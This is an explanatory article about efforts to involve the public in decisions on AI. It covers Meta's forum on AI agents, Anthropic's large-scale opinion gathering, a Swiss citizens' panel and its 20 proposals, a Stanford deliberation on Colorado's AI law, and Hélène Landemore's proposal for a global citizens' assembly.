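In November 2025, Meta and several other companies had 503 people in the United States and India discuss AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping on a user's behalf. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants wanted to approve risky actions themselves. They also preferred agents adapted to their culture, but wanted to describe that culture to the agent instead of having it guess from their location or language. The forum therefore covered a cultural question, though as a matter of product settings. Meta did not name any product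 or policy that changed as a result.

Anthropic has gathered opinions on a much larger scale. Landemore recounts that in 2023 the company trained a model on principles from roughly 1,000 Americans and found that model less biased in some areas than its standard one. In 2025 it used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 of its users in 159 countries. Yet the new constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in January 2026 was written by a small internal team, with advice from the model and a few outside experts.

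The Swiss exercise had the freest agenda. The organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people and selected 40 of the volunteers, who met for four days in November 2025 and decided for themselves which issues mattered most. Their 20 proposals included a levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, a right for authors to refuse the use of their work, and more money for sports clubs and theaters so that people would keep meeting in person. They also wanted a new federal office for AI and a task force on cybercrime.

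These 40 people thus considered distribution and culture alongside safety without much difficulty. They weren't a perfect sample, since few people will give up two weekends to discuss AI. A professor from the AI center that organized the event gave the introductory lecture, though participants rated the organizers' neutrality very highly. On average, participants came away with a better opinion of AI. No government had promised to act on their proposals, which the organizers called a "working basis" for later debate.

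Other exercises have had even less connection to a decision. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from around the United States and 52 from Colorado to discuss the proposals in Colorado's AI law. But the working group, not these participants, negotiated the rewrite.

Landemore wants to start with AI systems that could consult hundreds of millions of people within months, then hold slower discussions among people, ending in a global citizens' assembly. She admits that the systems might distort people's views, because an investigation by The Economist found that the values reflected in many leading models were more extreme than those of the average person in the countries surveyed. AI companies would also control the systems that summarize the public's views about those companies.

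A national citizens' assembly would be slower but could lead to a binding decision. In June 2026 an Irish parliamentary committee recommended one on AI, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An earlier Irish assembly recommended changing the constitutional ban on abortion, and voters repealed the ban in a 2018 referendum.
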